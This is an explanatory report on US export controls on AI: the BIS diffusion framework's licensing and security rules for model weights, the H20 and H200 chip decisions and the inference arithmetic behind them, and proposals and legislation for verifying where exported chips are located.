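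As with the reporting thresholds, BIS chose training compute because it tends to rise with performance and developers budget for it in advance, though it accepted that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to cause serious harm, for example by helping people without expert training build weapons.

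BIS would have reviewed licence applications for companies based outside the United States and the eighteen allies under a presumption of denial. American and allied companies could have used a licence exception to store weights in any country not under an arms embargo, provided that the building met security conditions. An American developer could have run its model in a data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have received a copy of the file without a licence that BIS expected to refuse. Brazilian customers could still have sent questions to the model and received answers through an application programming interface (API), because BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

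### The exemption for open models

4E091 did not apply to model weights that a developer had already published. BIS said it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies could adapt them for translation. BIS relied partly on a July 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA had recommended that the government gather better evidence on open models before deciding how to act.

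Under the framework, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to post them online for everyone. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. It also doubts that a better solution exists, because nobody can recall published weights and the US Constitution's protection of speech limits the government's power to restrict the publishing of code. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a commercial reason to keep its weights secret, but BIS could not require it to do so.

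BIS also exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, without the formal amendment that the EU needs to change its threshold.

The idea is sound, but BIS described the test for exempting closed models in two ways. Its explanation of the rule exempted closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open model, while the regulation compared numbers of operations. The results can differ, because developers need very different amounts of compute to reach the same capability. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had released openly a few weeks earlier, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and performed comparably to leading closed models. Suppose it was the best open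 model and a developer had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a slightly weaker closed one. The closed model would be exempt if judged by capability but not if judged by operations, assuming the number "needed" meant the number DeepSeek used. If it meant the number a typical developer would need, someone would have to estimate it.

Developers could make this assessment themselves, with BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify the model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's note to clients, suggested the second option if the idea of classifying your own model "gives you a headache (or nightmares)". Models were harder to assess than chips, because an exporter can find a chip's TPP on a data sheet but had to compare its model with a competitor's on an unspecified set of benchmarks and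 convert the result into operations.

### Fine-tuned models and models from abroad

Companies often train an open model further on their own data without publishing the result. BIS exempted these models too, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number used for the open-model comparison, whichever was higher. The exemption would have mattered mainly for future models. A company could add 2 × 10²⁵ operations to Llama 3.1 405B for a total of 5.8 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. If it added the same amount to an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and without the exemption it would need a licence to export the result.

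BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule to cover models trained outside the United States. Earlier rules of this kind cover goods from a foreign factory that uses American technology. For the new rule, BIS treated a data centre as the factory, its chips and servers as the "major component" of the plant, and the model weights as the product. American jurisdiction could therefore extend from chipmaking technology to a chip made in Taiwan, and from that chip to a model trained in Europe by a European company.

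A developer whose weights fell under US jurisdiction did not always need a licence. A French company, for example, could have used the exception for allies. But a Swiss company that trained a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations on H100s in Zurich would have needed a licence to copy its own weights to its servers in Germany, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. Further training on other hardware or storing the weights with fewer bits would not have removed the requirement, because BIS expressly included models modified in these ways.

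BIS justified this reach by claiming that nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without the kind of advanced chips it controlled. That was plausible in January 2025, when most such chips depended on American technology. The claim would become less plausible if China built enough advanced chips without that technology, and weights trained on those chips would fall outside the rule.

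### A file in a law built for shipments

Export law works best on things that exist in limited numbers and can be in only one place at a time. BIS can license 500 chips, a customs officer can count them, and an inspector can later visit the buyer to see whether it still has them or has shipped them to someone else.

A model with 405 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 810 gigabytes, which can be copied over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in less than two hours. Limiting a licence to a certain number of copies is pointless because one copy is as useful as a thousand. An inspector who finds the file on the buyer's server also can't tell from that whether other copies exist. BIS said it would examine every application closely because, after a single diversion, it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading.

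Because BIS classed model weights as technology, the rules on deemed exports could apply whenever a foreign employee in the United States worked with the weights. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so BIS exempted the permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or allied countries.

BIS could not track copies of the weights, so it regulated the data centres that stored them. These had to meet a demanding federal standard for cloud security, with yearly checks by outside assessors. Operators had to store the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, vet staff, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the model. RAND, a research organisation, had recommended similar measures in a 2024 report on securing model weights, including insider-threat programmes and stronger protection for the interfaces that give access to the weights.

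The most technical condition concerned the rate at which data could leave. An operator had to work out how much output each interface needed for its legitimate purpose and prevent it from exceeding that rate. If the weights could leave through the interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For the 810-gigabyte model, the dividing line is:

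810 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 15.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 51,000 bytes per second

At roughly four bytes per token, this is about 13,000 tokens of text a second, which a popular chatbot would easily exceed. The condition therefore allowed interfaces fast enough for a thief to take the model quickly, but required operators to make those interfaces hard to misuse. It also expressed the legal concern about copying as a quantity that engineers could measure, which the licence requirement alone did not do.

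Because these conditions were based on export law, BIS could impose them only on a company that wanted to send weights abroad or become a validated end user. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and did not seek that status had no security duties under the rule, although a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights there too.

### The argument over the rule

Supporters saw the framework as a way to use a temporary American advantage. Other countries wanted American chips, so the United States could ask for better security in return. BIS added that a staged release would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters spread.

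Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule sent 120 nations the message "that they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, called it one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. All four companies stood to lose sales or flexibility abroad. Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, and other compute analysts replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own developers, let alone for export. That reply was stronger for 2025 than for later years, though the caps ran until 2027.

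A European Commission spokesperson objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to a second tier, and said that EU members were "not a security risk". The technical parts of the rule did not answer this objection, because BIS had not shown what made Belgium safer than Austria, which the rule placed in a lower tier.

The industry was divided. Anthropic, which develops AI models and buys chips, supported the rule in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the low-volume limit. Under that limit, thirty buyers with different owners on paper could each have obtained 1,700 H100s without a licence. Their total of 51,000 would have slightly exceeded the national cap. To guard against this, BIS had only required buyers to certify their totals and exporters to report sales.

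People also disagreed about whether BIS had consulted anyone on the rule. Nvidia complained that the government had drafted it in secret. The White House described ten months of discussions with industry, Congress and foreign governments, and *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the rule the product of "a broad interagency process". Both accounts can be true, since companies may have discussed the aims without seeing the text. Unlike in 2022, BIS allowed comments before anyone had to comply, and by mid-May its docket listed 67 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

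### Withdrawal before the first test

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before comments were due. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS cited the burden on companies, the harm to relations with "second-tier" countries and the threat to innovation. None of these reasons concerned the 10²⁶ threshold, the size of the caps or the security conditions. BIS still aimed to keep advanced AI from China. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that on the same day BIS warned companies about training models for Chinese customers and about smuggling.

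The announcement did not itself repeal the regulation. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS formally revoked it, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The worldwide licence requirement for model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although the government had promised not to enforce it.

BIS finally removed the diffusion framework in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and dealt mainly with remote access to chips through data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists 4E091, its foreign direct product rule, the low-volume exception and the data-centre authorisations among the deleted parts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as writing that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

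The control on weights was never tested, because BIS stopped enforcing the rule eight months before 15 January 2026, the deadline for companies to meet its main security conditions, including the limits on output rates. No exporter had to prove that its model was weaker than the best open one, and no foreign developer had to decide whether to accept American jurisdiction over its weights. The government stopped the control for economic and diplomatic reasons, so its withdrawal is not evidence that controlling weights is impossible, but there is also no evidence that the control would have worked.

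## The H20 chip and the limits of technical advice

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip limits in October 2023. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of speed, and at first Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. Yet it can generate text for a single user faster than the H100. In April 2025 the US government blocked its sale to China. Within a year, the government had allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue, and had taken steps to allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Engineers could predict how each chip would perform in a data centre, but the decision whether to sell it to China was about trade and military power.

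### A slow processor with fast memory

Nvidia based the H20 on the H100's processor but gave it far less arithmetic capacity. It kept the links between chips at full speed, since BIS no longer limited them, and fitted faster memory:

| Specification | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 989 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
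| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Chip-to-chip rate | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is about 2.9 on the H100's 814-square-millimetre die. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification under the 2023 limits, which did not include memory bandwidth.

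### Why memory reads limit text generation

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from memory every weight the model uses and do about two operations with it. It cannot start on the next token until the current one is finished, because each token depends on the one before.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The weights fill 70 GB, so they fit on either chip. If the chip serves one user, the time it needs to read the weights sets the maximum speed:

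H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

Real systems are slower than this, but not because of the arithmetic. Each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, and both chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The H20 therefore needs about half a millisecond for the arithmetic and 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights. The H100 needs 0.07 and 21 milliseconds respectively, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

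When the chip processes a user's prompt, by contrast, it has all the tokens from the start, so it can read each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Its arithmetic speed then limits how fast it can work. A 10,000-token prompt takes at least 4.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.7 seconds on the H100. Training also handles many tokens at once, so if both chips sustain the same share of their peak speed, a training run that takes two months on H100s would take more than 13 months on the same number of H20s.

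### Serving many users at once

Companies rarely devote a chip to one user. They group requests into a batch, and the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. The reading takes about as long as before, while the arithmetic grows with every user. The H20 soon reaches its limit:

296 × 10¹² ÷ (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2,100 tokens per second for all users together

2,100 ÷ 57 ≈ 37 users

Adding a 38th user to the H20 slows down everyone's text. The H100 can serve about 295 users before arithmetic speed limits it, when it produces about 14,000 tokens per second. On this calculation, the H20 is faster for up to about 44 users, after which the H100 is faster by a factor of up to 6.7.

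Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20. Users share the model's weights, but each conversation has its own intermediate results, which the chip stores and rereads for every new token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.6 GB at 8 bits. Once the weights are loaded, the H100 has 10 GB left, enough for about six such conversations, and the H20 has 26 GB, enough for about 16. Each user would get roughly 42 tokens a second on either chip, but the H20 would serve more than twice as many users. Operators can reduce this advantage by spreading the model over several chips, which frees memory on each and lets the H100 use more of its arithmetic capacity.

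*The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the H20 at 20% faster than the H100 at inference, citing the newsletter SemiAnalysis. That nearly matches the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths (4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.19). The figure is therefore right for small batches and other work limited by memory reads, but it overstates the H20's relative speed for prompts and large batches.

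### Warnings about inference

SemiAnalysis had published its comparison on 9 November 2023, eight days before the revised limits took effect. At the time, training seemed the more important use of chips for building a leading model. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which generate far more tokens for each answer.

In March 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* warned that US controls concentrated on training hardware and did little to limit China's capacity for inference. China's computing infrastructure is fragmented, a serious handicap for training runs that need thousands of closely linked chips. ChinaTalk expected this fragmentation to matter less as inference grew, presumably because small groups of chips can answer users independently. The Institute for Progress added that inference had become part of building models as well as running them. Developers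 use it to write synthetic training data and to generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

BIS already knew that memory mattered. In December 2024 it had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. But the Institute for Progress pointed out that this restriction covered only memory sold separately, so Chinese companies could still buy the same kind inside an H20. Under the diffusion framework of January 2025, officials were to check the memory bandwidth of chips in the notification tier, but the H20 fell just below that tier.

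The institute proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict data-centre chips packaged with memory it already controlled, which would reuse existing definitions. Or it could make memory bandwidth a third parameter beside TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust later.

### The letter of April 2025

Either proposal needed a new rule. For the orders already placed, the Institute for Progress suggested the existing end-use control on supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. The think tank calculated how many H20s would reach the 32-bit figure:

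200 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (74 × 10¹²) ≈ 2,700 chips

It estimated that such a cluster would fill about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles, well inside the limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay within the law, the companies would have had to divide the chips among almost 500 separate clusters.

The estimate depends on the number format. The 74 trillion operations are in TF32, a format that Nvidia created for AI. It accepts 32-bit numbers but keeps only 19 bits of each for multiplication. With true 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 performs 44 trillion operations, and a supercomputer would need about 4,500 chips. An exporter's lawyer could argue for using the true 32-bit figure. Even then, the three companies would have needed about 290 clusters, and a large buyer has little reason to split its chips that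 way unless it is trying to avoid the control.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* described reports that the administration had paused its plans to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. NPR published that news on 9 April. Nvidia later told investors that the government had informed it the same day that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

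This "is informed" letter covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

A private letter thus made memory bandwidth a control parameter and set the limit at the level of one existing product. The Institute for Progress published its essay after 9 April, so it cannot have prompted the letter. Earlier warnings may have, but the government has not said where it got the idea.

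### Licences for a share of the revenue

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all, though the chip had not changed since April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to negotiations over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell China enough chips for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, but never the best ones.

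In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement was also hard to explain in terms of security, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a foreign military. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement the arrangement.

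By then China was discouraging purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. In August, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, compared with the $16 billion on order that spring.

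### The H200 and a limit on memory bandwidth

On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. It has only 20% more memory bandwidth. The H200 is therefore much better than the H20 for training, but only modestly better for answering a single user.

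The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. But officials now review an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. Otherwise they apply a presumption of refusal. DRAM is the memory that AI chips use for weights and working data.

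The drafting suggests that BIS had learned from the A800, which escaped the 2022 limits because Nvidia had reduced one figure. Under the new policy, a chip must stay below both limits to qualify for the easier review. BIS also defined memory bandwidth broadly. Exporters must count memory inside and outside the chip's package. They must also include any memory traffic that they leave out of the interconnect bandwidth figure, so a designer cannot keep that traffic out of both figures by relabelling it.

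Another condition makes it pointless to design chips specifically for China. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, measured in aggregate TPP since the product's launch. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would therefore have an allowance of zero.

The levels of the two limits have a simpler origin. AMD lists the MI325X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth:

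1,307 × 16 = 20,912

The TPP limit is less than half a per cent above that figure, and the bandwidth limit is 8% above the chip's rate. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) also puts the limits at roughly the level of those two chips. BIS gave no technical reason for either number. Trump had chosen the products five weeks earlier, and the agency set the limits to fit them. It issued the policy as a final rule without seeking public comment, so outside engineers had no formal chance to question the limits.

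Memory bandwidth also played a smaller role than the think tanks had wanted. It helped determine how officials reviewed a licence application, but the general test for whether a chip needed a licence still used TPP and performance density. A company that had received no letter could in principle design a chip with the H20's low TPP and even faster memory, and the January policy would not have stopped it.

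The testing requirement looks technical but also has a financial purpose. An independent American laboratory must test, inside the United States, samples from every shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel to the United States before they go to China. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that this detour allows the government to collect a 25% tariff. A tariff on imports also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The policy therefore covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse a direct shipment from Taiwan.

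### From approval to delivery

The Commerce Department approved far more chips than Chinese companies received. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,000. If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have equalled nearly 6 million H20s for training, or about 1 million H20s for generating text for single users.

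The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies, along with Baidu and BYD, which also received approvals, are on a Pentagon list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, one of the officials behind the 2022 controls, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list accounted for more than 30% of the chips, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Applicants had to confirm that no chips were for a "military end user", but the export regulations define that term separately from the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still qualify for approval.

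The laboratory test could confirm that a chip matched its specifications, but not who would use it. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, an approved buyer near Beijing. Reporters found no apparent activity at the company's listed address, and two analysts believed it might be a front for other firms.

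Outlook India reports that about ten companies had clearance to receive H200 chips by May 2026, but none had received any. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the companies had to keep most of their US allowance of chips outside the mainland.

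On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That sum covers all licensed Hopper chips, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* warns against treating it as H200 revenue alone.

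Reuters had reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Even at $12,000 each, the price the Institute for Progress used for the weaker H20, 600,000 chips would bring in $7.2 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the estimate is too high.

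Kress gave no reason for the halt on the earnings call. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, a Russian-language news report, quotes her as telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to anyone. If that is accurate, the company may have moved on to newer products. Tang and Tran had noted in February that American data centres were already retiring their H200s.

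### Denial or dependence

People who debated the H20 mostly agreed on what the chip could do but disagreed about what would happen after a sale, which cannot be determined from the chip's specifications.

Supporters of denial argue that computing power is China's main shortage and that every chip eases it. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have enough parts in stock for only about a million of them. It added that every H20 used manufacturing capacity at TSMC that could have made chips for American customers. BIS addressed this last concern in January 2026 by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice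 the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year.

The case for selling the chips is that refusing to sell them helps Huawei. AI developers write software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another kind takes time and money. While Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and less revenue to invest. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, and Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Critics could easily explain the policy by the billions of dollars Nvidia had at stake. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, thinks that explanation misses a real strategic argument for exporting inference capacity. His argument fits the H20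 much better than the H200, because the H20 is good at running models but poor at training them, while the H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100.

Much depends on whether American chips sold in China replace Chinese ones or add to the total supply. In late 2026 they would mostly have added to it. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes an analyst who said that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. If Huawei can sell everything its suppliers make, Nvidia takes no sales from it in the short term. The longer-term effect is less clear, because Chinese companies will build more factories if they expect to be cut off. An adviser to the Chinese government told the newspaper that American curbs gave the country "a window period to grow ourselves".

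Other critics think both camps exaggerate the importance of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites more efficient algorithms and DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. It recommends adding controls on cloud access and on how people use models, though it accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *America's Technology Siege Is Working* would keep chips from China while American technology becomes established in the rest of the world, pursuing dependence on that technology without selling chips to China.

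The dependence argument also works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, by one analyst's estimate in The Straits Times, so existing dependence was considerable. But Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyers also bought domestic chips, in a ratio that Tang and Tran give as 70:30. They concluded in February 2026 that the H200 would help China through its shortage without changing its plans to replace American chips. Beijing later refused to admit most of the H200s, which supports their conclusion about its plans. The refusal also meant that the chips relieved the shortage less than either side in Washington had expected.

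## Checking where chips are after they are sold

An export licence states where a chip is going, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few ways to find out whether the chip stays there. Since 2023 researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to provide some of the evidence. By December 2026 the Senate's annual defence bill included a requirement to check exported AI chips, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to run software that reports where their chips are.

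### From monitoring training to locating chips

In the earliest detailed proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. An inspector could later test whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the training the owner had declared. The scheme also needed a record of who owned the chips, since an owner could otherwise train a model on hardware that no inspector knew about.

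The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposed that chips contain secure components that could report on their use or prevent them from running without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms of this general kind. It cites the CNAS estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

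*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded that a software-only check on a chip's location was feasible in the near future. It would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. BIS named this type of check as one way for a national data-centre operator to prove that its chips had not left the country, as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out. That provision was part of the January 2025 diffusion framework, which BIS never enforced.

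### The evidence of smuggling

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites evidence that AI chips are being diverted to China, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The New York Times found vendors in Shenzhen openly selling H100s, and the Financial Times traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

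*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS paper, set out a plan to prevent chip smuggling to China. It came out a month after members of Congress introduced a bill on the subject. Grunewald is a former software engineer with a degree in computer engineering, and Tim Fist had previously worked on *Secure, Governable Chips*.

In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged a much larger operation, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). They said that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks in unmarked boxes. They also alleged that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims, but if they are true, an inspector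 who only counts machines can be fooled.

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through regional routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The two figures measure different things. Documented cases give only a minimum because successful smugglers leave few records.

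### Timing a reply

IAPS favoured a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It relies on a secret key inside the chip, with which the chip can sign a message to prove its identity. A check has three steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.

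The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so the time sets a maximum distance. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious regulator might allow for radio links, whose signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, and set the limit at 1,500 km.

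Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data centre in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther away. The same check is much harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, because a reply would have to reach a server there within about a millisecond. That leaves little time to sign the reply and send it over the network.

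An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow network may therefore make an honest owner's chip look farther away than it is, but a chip in Beijing cannot appear to be in Singapore as long as its key remains secret. This is the method's main advantage over GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and do not penetrate data-centre walls. IAPS accepts that the delay method is much less precise than GPS, but considers it precise enough for export controls, which usually depend on the country a chip is in, not its street address.

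The method gives no information about a chip that is switched off or disconnected, so it is of little help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when investigators think most smuggling occurs. A missing reply may mean that a chip is in China, in storage or under repair. A reply also does not show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company can rent one abroad without moving it.

Checking chips at scale can also produce many false alarms. If a regulator checks a million chips and one in a thousand fails to respond on a given day, it has 1,000 missing responses to explain, most of which probably have harmless causes. Someone has to decide how long an owner may take to repair a connection before a missing response counts as a warning sign.

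### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is a former particle physicist who has designed several computer chips, according to Reuters. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes him as the only member of Congress with a doctorate in physics. In spring 2025 he told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

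Foster wanted regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, required only tracking. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks on advanced chips.

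The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) required the Commerce Department to make exporters fit chips with location verification within 180 days. It also required the department to study ways to change the functions of illegally acquired chips, such as stopping smuggled ones from working, and ways to verify what a chip was computing.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page that follows the bill. Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered another version in June, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes enough of the March text for a comparison:

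| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on the chip | A mechanism to verify whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same kind of mechanism, as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule must require reports of failed checks | The final rule may require reports of failed checks |
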